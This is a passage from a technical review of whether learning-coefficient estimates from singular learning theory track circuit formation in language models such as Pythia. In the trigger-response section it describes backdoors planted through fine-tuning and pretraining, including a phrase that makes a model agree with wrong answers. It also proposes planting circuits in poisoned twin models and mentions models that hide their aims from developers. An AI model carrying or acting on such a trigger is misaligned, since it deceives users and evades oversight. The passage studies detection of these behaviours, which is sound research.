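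The components' roles also changed during training. In strings with two types of bracket, the most damaging of three layer 7 heads to ablate was head 4 at step 1,000, head 5 by step 3,000 and head 2 by step 5,000. By step 32,000 the model did better without head 4 or head 5. The number of components needed to recover 80% of the preference fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end of training. The team remeasured ablation effects at every checkpoint, so the comparison reflects these changes, but it uses the same division into 26 circuit components and 118 others throughout.

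### Measuring geometry where predictions are preserved

The standard sampler had moved the weights so far that the model's predictions collapsed, so Ji and colleagues imposed the limits on the draws directly. They displaced one component at a time in random directions, measuring each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. They discarded any draw that left the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, and counted the remaining draws more heavily the less they changed the predictions. With displacements of 2.5% of the typical weight size, practically every draw stayed inside the region. At 10%, every draw stayed inside for 88.5% of the combinations of component and checkpoint tested. At 20%, this fell to 52% of combinations.

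Inside this region the loss is almost perfectly quadratic. At the 2.5% displacement, the average loss was typically within 0.04% of the value predicted from the Fisher information. The team could therefore calculate the curvatures for all 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint, then use the finite-temperature formula to get the estimate at any setting without sampling.

At a low inverse temperature, the formula's estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, the sum of all the curvatures. At a high inverse temperature, it approaches the number of directions with curvatures above the threshold. The team calls this the large-temperature count, although the inverse temperature is large, not the temperature. The count is closer to the learning coefficient than the Fisher trace is, but it never settled on a final value because the curvatures have no clear gap.

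This design fixes the sampler's problem but leaves almost nothing in the estimate beyond curvature. At one high setting, the median contribution from everything other than the Fisher information was 0.032%. The study can therefore show whether a count of curvatures is more informative than their sum, but it can hardly test whether anything beyond curvature matters.

### Agreement at the final checkpoint

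The team ranked the 144 components of the fully trained model by their estimates and by the effect of ablating them. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean the two orders are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. Components that mattered more for matching brackets thus tended to be more tightly constrained. The correlation was 0.51 among the 128 attention heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLP blocks, so the agreement does not come merely from a difference between the two kinds of component.

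The estimates came from a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move, run at settings where the finite-temperature formula is nearly linear. Their ranking of the components was almost identical to the ranking by Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997. Ranking the components by Fisher information alone would have produced the same agreement.

The result also depends on how displacements are scaled. The correlation was 0.64 when the team scaled displacements to each matrix, and 0.86 when they applied displacements of the same absolute size to every weight. The exact learning coefficient could not change in this way, because rescaling the parameters multiplies every volume by a constant and leaves the exponent in the volume law unchanged. The difference in correlation therefore arises because the measurement is finite, and theory gives no basis for choosing between the two scalings.

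Agreement was much weaker for brackets in natural text, where the correlation fell to 0.16 overall and to −0.18 among attention heads. The overall figure may be misleading, because the natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the team had not looked for a circuit in natural text. With displacements of equal absolute size, the correlation was 0.56.

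The circuit still matters on natural text, where removing the stack directions lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. Ablation ranked the components similarly on both kinds of input, with a correlation of 0.67, so largely the same parts of the model were at work. Yet under the main settings, the geometry no longer identified them on natural text, which is what an engineer monitoring a frontier model would be working with.

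### Agreement during training

The comparison across checkpoints is more directly relevant to reading curves. For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated the change in each geometric measure between consecutive checkpoints with the change in the component's ablation effect. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The last column of the table uses the median ablation effect across the whole model instead of the component's own.

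| Measure | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | Against the model-wide median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.51 for the Fisher trace is the study's main positive result. It was above zero for 97% of the components, and in a subset of 33 components it was 0.55 on both the original inputs and a fresh batch. The earlier sweep with the standard sampler found almost no such agreement between changes. That sweep used a probe's accuracy instead of ablation effects for comparison, but the contrast suggests that confining the draws and measuring effects by intervention make a difference.

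Much of the agreement between Fisher traces and ablation effects reflects a model-wide trend. A component's Fisher trace followed the typical ablation effect across the model almost as well as it followed that component's own ablation effect. When the team paired each component's trace with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.26. A rise in one component's trace is therefore fair evidence that components in general have begun to matter more for the task, but weaker evidence that this particular component has.

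An experiment with spliced checkpoints helps explain this. The Fisher trace of a component depends on its own weights, on the signals it receives from earlier layers, and on how strongly later layers respond to its output. To measure how much each part contributed to the change in the trace between two checkpoints, the team built hybrid models that took each part from one checkpoint or the other. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, earlier layers for 35% and later layers for 44%. Most traces rose late in training because of the incoming signals, while changes in the components' own weights typically lowered them. Locating a change by finding the component whose curve moved could therefore identify the wrong part of the model.

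The third measure in the table is how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Its near-perfect agreement with ablation is partly expected, because ablation is a stronger version of the same intervention, scaling the output to zero. The measure may be useful for finding important components with little compute, but it is not a learning coefficient, so its success does not support reading learning-coefficient curves.

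### Why a circuit can grow while its count stays level

The large-temperature count is specific to each component, unlike the Fisher trace. Its changes tracked changes in ablation effects fairly well outside the circuit but hardly at all inside it.

Ji and colleagues explain this by the difference between counting directions and adding up their curvatures. At their setting, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 contributes 0.4995 to the count, just below the maximum of 0.5. If training makes this direction ten times steeper, its contribution to the Fisher trace grows tenfold, but its contribution to the count rises by less than 0.0005. A barely used direction with a curvature of 0.0000001 contributes 0.045 to the count, and the same tenfold increase raises that to 0.25. On this account, a circuit component becomes more influential along directions that the task already constrains. A less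 specialized component still has directions near the threshold, so its count can rise.

The exact coefficient would behave the same way, since it does not depend on steepness. The curve can therefore stay level while a circuit's influence on the output grows quickly. This is a serious limitation for anyone monitoring for dangerous capabilities, because a mechanism might form early with little effect and become important later.

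The team had also adjusted the count's correlations for the Fisher trace, so the figure of 0.09 measures only what the count adds beyond the trace. Despite this low value, the count may still have changed as the circuit grew.

These correlations also provide little evidence about how the circuit formed. In strings with two types of bracket, a probe for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket had an R² of 0.03 before training, 0.56 at step 2,000 and 0.68 at the end, so about four fifths of the improvement had occurred by step 2,000. The team used six checkpoints to choose their settings and based the statistics on the other 148. Only ten of those precede step 2,000, so the results mostly describe a circuit that already existed. They leave open whether the count rises when a circuit first forms, although none of the local measures followed the probe's accuracy over training.

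### Groups of components, and the authors' conclusion

Measuring components one at a time can miss their combined effect, as it did for the eight heads of layer 0. At step 32,000, removing all eight together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing each one separately added up to only 0.08. The remaining heads could evidently compensate when one was removed. By the end of training, the two figures were much closer, at 1.56 and 1.33, so the heads had become less interchangeable. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of the separate effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). The theoretical warning about redundant parts thus applies to a real language model.

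A measure of how far a change in one component alters the model's response to another, which the Fisher information cannot capture, did somewhat better. In 43 pairs from the circuit, its course over training correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra effect of ablating both components at once, compared with about 0.05 in matched control pairs. The association is weak, but it held on three fresh batches of strings.

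Ji and colleagues conclude that the geometry can be interpreted mechanistically, provided that the draws stay where predictions are preserved and each measure is used to answer the right question. In their view, the Fisher trace follows the general course of causal effects in the model, while the count and the scaling measure follow a component's own role. They note that their study is limited to one model, one artificial task, one main batch of inputs and one fixed set of units.

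The evidence supports a link between local geometry and causal importance, which nobody had shown before in a model of this size. It gives less support for inferring a new mechanism from a learning-coefficient curve. Apart from the measure that nearly duplicates ablation, the Fisher trace agreed best with the circuit's changes, but it mainly reflects a trend across the model. The count is closer to what singular learning theory is about, but it added almost nothing inside the one circuit the team had shown to exist.

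### Other circuits that could serve as targets

One circuit in one training run is not enough to answer the question, but the same suites contain others. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the Pythia checkpoints, in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to continue with "Mary". The team used an automatic method to score every connection in the network by its approximate effect on the task, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

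In the circuit that Tigges and colleagues studied most closely, for the task with the two names, interventions showed that the algorithm stayed the same while the parts changed. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens across models of different sizes. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, near step 14,000. The algorithm was largely the same in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

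Such a handover would be a demanding test for the refined coefficients. If they track the roles of individual heads, the estimate for this head on sentences of this kind should change near step 14,000. An estimate for the whole circuit should change much less, because the algorithm stayed the same. The range of model sizes would also allow a modest test of transfer, since the largest of these models has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest that learned the task. However, the number of components in a circuit tended to grow with model size and sometimes fluctuated during training for no known reason, so an estimate for a whole circuit might fluctuate too.

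The formation of the induction circuit can be dated more precisely. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) measured attention heads at 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In both models, the main previous-token head's attention to the preceding token jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction followed, and both changes occurred between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models they examined.

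It is even possible to predict the date before training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch and context sizes and fitted an equation to the step U at which induction heads began to emerge:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of texts in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each text. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, some from the Pythia suite. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, so the equation gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is earlier than the other dates because it marks the start of the rise, and it fits Li's finding that the previous-token head was already partly formed at step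 512.

The weakness of this target is that its checkpoints are far apart. Pythia has none between steps 256 and 512, or between 512 and 1,000. Many other quantities change in those two intervals, so a change in the learning-coefficient curve there is only weak evidence that the curve tracks the circuit. Li had the same problem with a measure computed from the attention weights. It changed together with the circuit, and the checkpoints were too far apart to show which changed first.

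Repeated training runs would help separate effects that recur from accidents of a single run. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs to the Pythia suite, giving ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, and the runs also differ in the order of the training data. With ten runs per size, researchers could check whether a feature of the curve shifts when the circuit forms earlier or later, and how often the feature appears without the circuit.

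The OLMo models cover later parts of training that look more like current practice. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5.9 trillion tokens, roughly 20 times Pythia's total, with separate stages for language, reasoning and long contexts. The developers have not released checkpoints from its earliest phase. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first checkpoint of the original OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

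OLMo is therefore unsuitable for dating early circuits, but its training data changed at known points, the borders between its stages. If estimates on a fixed set of texts jumped at every border, researchers would need interventions to find out whether a mechanism had also changed.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) offer a less conventional target in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into many simpler features, to seven checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. About 50 features in each model stayed stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start of training. In Pythia-160M, removing all of these features at once raised the loss by 0.90 nats, while removing a similar number of less persistent features raised it by 0.57. In Pythia-410M, the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

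The team found this group without using loss geometry, and at least 59% of it was present by step 1,000 in both models. It is still a rough ground truth, because the uncertainty ranges of the two figures for the smaller model overlap and seven checkpoints give only coarse dates. A feature also has no parameters of its own, so it is unclear which refined coefficient should respond to it.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

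With this many circuits, checkpoints, components and sampler settings, a researcher could easily find a match by chance. Suppose a curve through 154 checkpoints has ten marked changes at random places, and a change counts as a match if it falls in the same interval as the circuit's formation or in a neighbouring one. The chance of at least one match is then about 18%. If the researcher also tries several settings or heads, a match becomes likely even when the curve contains no information about the circuit.

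Registering a test in advance removes this freedom, because researchers publish their predictions, settings and scoring rules before they see the data and report every result afterwards. Ji and colleagues partly did this. They fixed the estimator, the comparison with the Fisher information and the limits of the region before they compared checkpoints, and they excluded the six checkpoints used to choose settings from the statistics. But those six came from the same training run as the rest.

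Li went further and wrote down the questions before downloading any checkpoint. One was whether the weights would show, before the induction circuit formed, which head would become the main previous-token head. They did not, and Li reported this failure along with several others. The study is a useful precedent for the learning coefficient because its measure clearly distinguished the previous-token heads in a trained Pythia model but did not identify the main one in advance.

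A registered test of learning-coefficient curves could start with small models trained for the purpose, since new runs can have as many early checkpoints as the test needs. Experimenters could use the equation of Aoyama and colleagues to change when the induction circuit forms. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the equation gives an onset at about step 2,800 with batches of 16 texts and about step 780 with batches of 512. Aoyama and colleagues also found conditions in which induction heads never form, such as texts of 16 tokens or fewer. Runs under those conditions would supply the controls that earlier tests in small networks mostly lacked.

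The predictions might then look like this.

| Setting | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| batches of 16 and of 512 texts | estimates for the induction heads change near steps 2,800 and 780 | they change at the same step in both, or at no particular step |
| texts of 16 tokens | no comparable change in any head | a change of similar size |
| new seeds of Pythia-160M | when a name-mover head loses its role, its estimate changes and the estimate for the whole circuit stays level | both change, or neither does |
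| Pythia-2.8B, with settings chosen on Pythia-160M | the same pattern as in the smaller model | the pattern appears only after new tuning |

The published dates for Pythia-160M could not be used to test the third prediction, because the people analysing the curves might already know them. New seeds would avoid this if the team dating the handovers by ablation worked separately from the team reading the curves.

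The registration would also have to state how large a change must be, relative to the variation between repeated runs of the sampler, and how close in time it must fall. It would need to compare the learning coefficient with simpler measures: the ordinary loss, the size of the weights and the Fisher trace. Because changing the batch size shifts other developments too, a match in the first row would be weak evidence unless the control runs in the second row showed no such change.

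## Planting known circuits in larger models

Researchers who build a circuit themselves can get a more complete ground truth than interventions provide, and they have it before anyone measures the geometry. They can compile a program into weights, train a network to match a given algorithm, train one with so few nonzero weights that its circuits become readable, or train a model to respond to a trigger. Nobody appears to have published a learning-coefficient estimate for a circuit planted in any of these ways, so we have to use the theory and how each method treats the weights to judge whether such a test would work.

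### Compiled programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. Those that act on each position separately become MLP blocks, and those that move information between positions become attention heads. The compiler builds a block for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP block marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks so far, so the input "xacx" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

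The ground truth is complete, but the weights need not lie at a loss minimum. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that when a program outputs categories, the compiler sets the weights to give the right labels without minimizing the usual loss. Scaling up the output weights would make the model more confident and lower the loss. The compiled weights are therefore on a slope, where the standard learning-coefficient estimate can turn negative. Measuring loss against the compiled model's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues did in Pythia-1B, would remove the slope.

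Most compiled weights are exactly zero. In an idle MLP block, changing the weights affects the output only if both the incoming and the outgoing weights change. The loss then behaves roughly like a²b², where a and b are the changes to the incoming and outgoing weights. For a loss of this form, estimates approach the learning coefficient extremely slowly. An estimate for the whole model would reflect many idle weights as well as the planted program.

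Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by using gradient descent to compress their signals into fewer dimensions. The program for counting x's went from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, and only a check of its internals revealed that the planted mechanism had changed. Its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the compiled version's, and it stored each token's destination as a single number instead of using a separate entry for every possible destination.

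One recommendation is to treat tests on compiled models, whose weights are built from a known program, as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Such tests show even less about the learning coefficient, because a compiled model has no training history and gives a single estimate instead of a curve. Compiling a series of programs, each one operation longer than the last, could at least show whether the estimate changes when a known operation is added.

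### Networks trained to match an algorithm

Gupta and colleagues plant circuits by training. They run a network on one input but replace one component's output with what that component produced on another input. They make the corresponding swap in a compiled model of the algorithm and train the network to match that model's answer. An earlier version of this method let components outside the circuit do part of the computation. Their stricter version also swaps those components' outputs and penalizes the network if its answer changes.

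The resulting collection has 86 small transformers, and in the 16 main ones both kinds of swap gave the right answer every time on the validation data. The weight distributions of these 16 resemble those of ordinary trained networks much more closely than compiled weights do. However, setting components outside the circuit to zero sometimes changed the output. The team accepts that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable. The training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports applying it to 30 further programs and keeping the 8 that passed a check.

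This route suits the learning coefficient best, because running the swap test on each training checkpoint shows when the circuit formed without using the loss geometry. The main complication is which loss to use. If the sampler uses only the ordinary task loss, it can drift to parameters that solve the task in another way. If it also uses the swap penalties, the coefficient can only stay the same or rise, because the penalties can only shrink the region of parameters whose loss is within tolerance. A planted circuit may then look more constrained than one a network learned by itself.

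Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every answer was right. As a model becomes confident, its curvatures can drop below what the sampler can detect, so the learning-coefficient curve can fall while the circuit stays intact. For a choice between two answers, the curvature with respect to the log-odds is p(1−p), where p is the probability of the right answer, so it drops from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

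The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. The model that identifies the right name in a sentence about two people has six layers with four attention heads each.

### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections.

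People can understand these circuits well enough to predict mistakes, even though nobody designed them. One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model failed on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually.

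Sparse models allow a check on the sampler's estimates that ordinary transformers do not. The nine weights in the quotation-mark circuit have a joint coefficient of at most 4.5, and they are few enough that a computer could measure the volume directly and compare the result with the sampler's estimate. The zeroed weights would have to stay frozen, because the sparsity rule may have kept training from giving some of them other values, and a sampler that could move them might find a lower loss than the checkpoint's.

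A learning-coefficient curve from such a run would be harder to interpret because training starts with all weights available and gradually reduces the number that may be nonzero. In a model with a million weights, of which one in a thousand may be nonzero at the end, this schedule alone would lower the highest possible coefficient from 500,000 to 500.

Sparse training also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training for the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible for frontier models. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of internal signals. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which made it more likely to produce the other mark. If this method works more widely, it could carry some of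 the ground truth over to ordinary models.

### Trigger responses

Researchers can plant a trigger in a model of any size. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. Researchers fine-tune a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and train the model to agree with the user. If the planting succeeds, the model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase, while its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%.

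Experimenters who plant a behaviour know what it is and when it appeared, but not the mechanism behind it. Studies of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, show how hard it is to determine the mechanism. Gaperon's developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, a few Latin words that make the model switch from English to French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that cause the switch in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the switch became. They used a similar test to identify the heads that carry information about which language ordinary text is in.

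Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same on both lists, far more than expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing components rather than forming a new circuit. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), however, finds that in the 8-billion-parameter model the trigger's signal travels in directions that ordinary language processing does not interfere with. *LLM Forensics* (2026) again finds reuse of existing language components. Both accounts could be right if the trigger shares heads with ordinary language processing but uses different directions.

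If a trigger mostly reuses existing heads, it may add few new constraints, and the learning-coefficient curve may stay nearly flat. Knowing the behaviour is not enough to tell whether the flat curve is a failure to detect it or a correct sign that no new circuit formed.

A trigger added by fine-tuning is also weak evidence about how circuits form in pretraining. Fine-tuning is short and starts from a network that already has most of the parts it needs, whereas the induction circuit forms when the model can do very little. Gaperon's trigger is better evidence in this respect because it was in the pretraining data.

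### Choosing between two algorithms

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) comes closest to measuring the coefficient of a chosen mechanism. It uses small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. One possible rule accepts a string if its parentheses nest properly, and another accepts it if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The two rules agree on every training string, so a network can learn either one. Its answers on withheld strings, where the rules disagree, show which one it learned.

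The free energy formula favours the solution with the lower coefficient when losses are equal, so Wang and Murfet tried to raise one solution's coefficient by changing the data. They chose the new examples using susceptibilities, which measure how an average over the sampler's draws changes when a training example is given more weight. One set contained strings that would nest properly without two extra closing parentheses, and the other contained strings whose counts of opening and closing parentheses differed by two. They estimated the coefficients of 15 existing networks on each version of the data, then trained 100 new networks on each version. Accuracy on the withheld strings is near 1 for networks that learned nesting and near 0 for those that learned counting.

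| Training data | Predicted change in the estimate | Measured change | Mean accuracy of new networks on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | none | none | 0.310 |
| more almost-nested strings | rises for nesting networks | rises for nesting networks, hardly changes for counting networks | 0.004 |
| more almost-equal strings | rises for counting networks | falls for all, most for nesting networks | 0.497 |

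Only one of the two predictions about the estimate was right, but in both cases the new networks shifted towards the rule whose estimate had fallen relative to the other's. This is encouraging for using the coefficient to predict which solution training will find. But two comparisons are not many, and a simpler explanation may be that strings that almost nest are hard for a network still learning to check nesting. The experiment also measured finished networks, so it does not test whether a curve shows an algorithm forming.

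### Controlling the induction circuit

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet changed when the induction circuit forms in the 3-million-parameter language model whose training stages Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They calculated the susceptibility of each of the model's 16 heads to each token in a large sample of the training data. The second-largest pattern of variation in these susceptibilities separated tokens that complete a repeated sequence from other tokens. They then retrained the model with the sequence-completing tokens that showed this pattern most strongly counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, using four random seeds for each weight.

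The heads' attention patterns, which do not depend on the susceptibilities, showed when the circuit formed. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models trained with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

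The experiment shows that the circuit depends on the data selected using susceptibilities. It does not show that susceptibilities were needed to select that data, because none of the four conditions used a simpler rule, such as reweighting every token that completes a repeated pair. Wang and Murfet tracked the 16 models using attention scores, susceptibilities and the loss, but not learning-coefficient curves. Adding those curves would be valuable because the runs include circuits that form at different times and controls in which the circuit hardly forms.

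### How far control supports measurement

Susceptibilities and learning-coefficient estimates come from the same draws but are different quantities. Let φ(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the checkpoint's loss. The estimate is nβ times the average of φ over the draws. The susceptibility to a training example is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here ℓ is the loss on that example, L is the average loss, and the covariance is taken over the draws. Up to a constant, χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as the example gains weight. But φ is still defined on the original data, whereas an estimate on the reweighted data would use the reweighted loss.

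The difference can be large enough that a susceptibility predicts a change in the coefficient that does not happen. Suppose φ = ½μw², the localization is weak, and extra weight on an example makes the valley 10% steeper. The draws move closer to the checkpoint, so the average of the original φ falls by about 9% and the susceptibility is negative. But the new loss is 10% higher at every point, so the two changes cancel. The estimate stays at 1/2, as it should, since steepness does not affect the coefficient. Such a mismatch might explain the wrong prediction in the parentheses experiment, which Wang and Murfet tentatively attribute to changes in the data too large for a linear approximation.

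The results for larger models need the same caution. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used susceptibilities to reduce a 9-billion-parameter reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses. Mean accuracy over five seeds rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the wrong response was more elaborate in style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the right response was more elaborate. Reweighting the data by length alone worked far worse.

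The reweighting had one serious side effect, a 44.1-point fall in accuracy on the second kind of comparison for harmless questions that sound dangerous. The team traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the label favoured a long answer over a short refusal. Restoring these pairs to their normal weight reduced the fall to 13.3 points. The example weights also produced gains in other Gemma 2 models, of 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion, but only 2.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

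The draws were evidently good enough for this purpose, but the team was trying to change losses on a benchmark, and its method works despite errors that would ruin a learning-coefficient curve. Adding a constant to the loss of every draw shifts the learning-coefficient estimate but leaves a covariance unchanged. Multiplying all the covariances by the same factor doesn't matter either, because the team tuned the reweighting strength by trial. But reading a curve means comparing levels across checkpoints, so a constant or factor that drifts during training would look like a change in the network.

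### A blind test with planted twins

A direct test would be to plant circuits in some training runs and have people try to find them from the curves alone. Suppose one team trains 20 pairs of 160-million-parameter language models, with a different random seed for each pair. At a random step in the middle of pretraining, a marker phrase followed by a short list of words starts to appear in the data. The text after the list depends on the model.

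| Model | Word after the list | Extra training signal |
|---|---|---|
| planted twin | always the first word of the list | swap penalties make chosen heads carry the answer |
| unplanted twin | a random word from the list | swap penalties keep the same heads from affecting the answer |
| third model, for some pairs | always the first word of the list | none |

Lasnier and colleagues object to comparing clean and poisoned models because the poisoned data may change much besides the trigger's circuitry. Training both twins on the phrase equally often addresses this objection. The third model would show whether a circuit that forms without the penalties changes the curve in the same way as a forced one.

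The training team would date each circuit with swap tests and ablations. A script would then estimate the coefficients, using settings fixed in advance on separate practice runs, and label the curves at random. The analysts would not know the phrase, the starting steps, the number of planted models or which models were twins. For each run, they would judge whether and when a circuit had formed, first from curves for general text, as if they did not know what to look for, and then from curves for the marked passages. A second group would make the same judgements from the loss, the size of the weights and the Fisher trace. If that group did equally well, the learning coefficient would have added nothing.

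The report would give the share of planted circuits the analysts missed, the share of unplanted runs in which they saw one, and the typical error in their dates. Twenty pairs would give only rough estimates. If the analysts missed 4 of the 20 circuits, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 6% to 44%. If they raised no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Bringing that limit below 5% would take about 60 unplanted runs without a false alarm.

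The usefulness of a curve also depends on how often circuits form. Suppose an engineer examines 100 stretches of training and a new circuit forms in 10 of them. With a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, the engineer would flag 8 of those 10 stretches and about 13 with no new circuit, so most of the alarms would be false.

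## Arguments that the gap cannot be bridged, and the replies

Even a blind test with planted circuits would use circuits that somebody already knew. Some critics doubt that tests on known circuits, however many succeed, could justify reading a curve in a frontier model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised several objections in an online discussion in 2024, though he said he was not very familiar with singular learning theory, and Daniel Murfet replied.

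### Cases where one could simply have looked

Greenblatt objected that in every successful test, researchers could have answered the same question without the learning coefficient. For example, they could test the 3-million-parameter language model on repeated patterns to find out when it learned to continue them. The coefficient would be most useful where such checks are unavailable, as in a model that hides its aims from its developers, but in those cases nobody could find out whether the reading was correct. Greenblatt accepted that the tests confirmed some non-trivial predictions of the theory, but he did not count them as evidence that the method is useful.

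Murfet replied that researchers had chosen these networks because they could verify the results independently. He also argued that kinds of evidence differ in inductive strength, his term for how many further conclusions they support. An isolated experiment supports a conclusion about the network studied, while one that confirms a general theory also lends some support to the theory's other predictions, including those about networks nobody has examined.

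Physicists use theory to extend laboratory results to places they cannot visit, but this works only for claims that the theory makes. The volume law and the free energy formula apply to networks of any size, but nobody has proved that a change in the coefficient marks a change in a circuit. When the two changes coincide in a small network, the experiment confirms an empirical regularity that may fail in larger networks even if the theorems still hold. The same limit applies to predictions about behaviour on new inputs because, as Skalse objected, the theory does not explain why networks generalize well.

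*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues (2025), makes a wider case for theory. It argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data and still compute their answers differently, so behavioural tests alone cannot establish how a model will act in new situations. The paper compares AI with the steam engine. Engineers developed the engine by trial and error, but fatal accidents at extreme pressures and temperatures showed that they needed thermodynamics to make it safe. The comparison supports having some theory, though not necessarily singular learning theory. The paper also concedes that the level of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

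The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Greenblatt and Murfet both described evidence that researchers could in principle collect. Greenblatt said he would change his mind substantially if the theory notably improved predictions of how models behave. Murfet granted that the method should be judged by its results, and that these had yet to arrive.

### Changes that almost any measure would show

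Greenblatt also argued that the changes in the small language model were so large that almost any test for a major change in the network would have detected them. He preferred a simpler explanation for the stages, in which a capability depends on several parts that have to work together.

Suppose a model's success rate at a task is the product of the strengths of two parts. If both have a strength of 10%, the model succeeds 1% of the time, and raising one part to 20% adds only one percentage point. If the other part is already at 90%, the same improvement adds nine points. The benefit of strengthening either part is therefore small at first and grows as the other improves, so performance rises slowly, then rapidly, and then levels off. This account predicts stages without using the learning coefficient.

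Murfet answered that in mid-2023 he had used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the coefficient falls. The team later found one such stage in the language model and two in the regression transformer. Other measures may also reflect these changes, and Murfet gave the size of the layer normalization weights as an example. But a researcher could track thousands of quantities, and he doubted that anyone would have picked out that one without the learning-coefficient curve. The trace of the Hessian did not seem to show the change in the stage called LR4.

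The reply shows that the curve is not always a copy of the loss. It also gives an example of a prediction made before the observation, though a loose one, since it specified neither when the stage would occur nor the mechanism. Murfet has connected these falls with pruning in the developing brain, and suggests that a component whose coefficient has risen and then fallen should be harder to change with further training. This prediction is more specific, and researchers could test it by retraining the component before and after the fall.

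Greenblatt's rival explanation need not matter to an engineer, who wants to know whether the curve marks a stage, whatever caused it. The objection's point about the loss is more damaging. Murfet told AXRP that inferring stages from the small bumps in the loss curve alone would have felt like reading tea leaves, but that the bumps are believable once other evidence shows that the stages exist. A learning-coefficient curve for a frontier model could also need other evidence to be believable, and that evidence would be missing.

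### How much an easy success is worth

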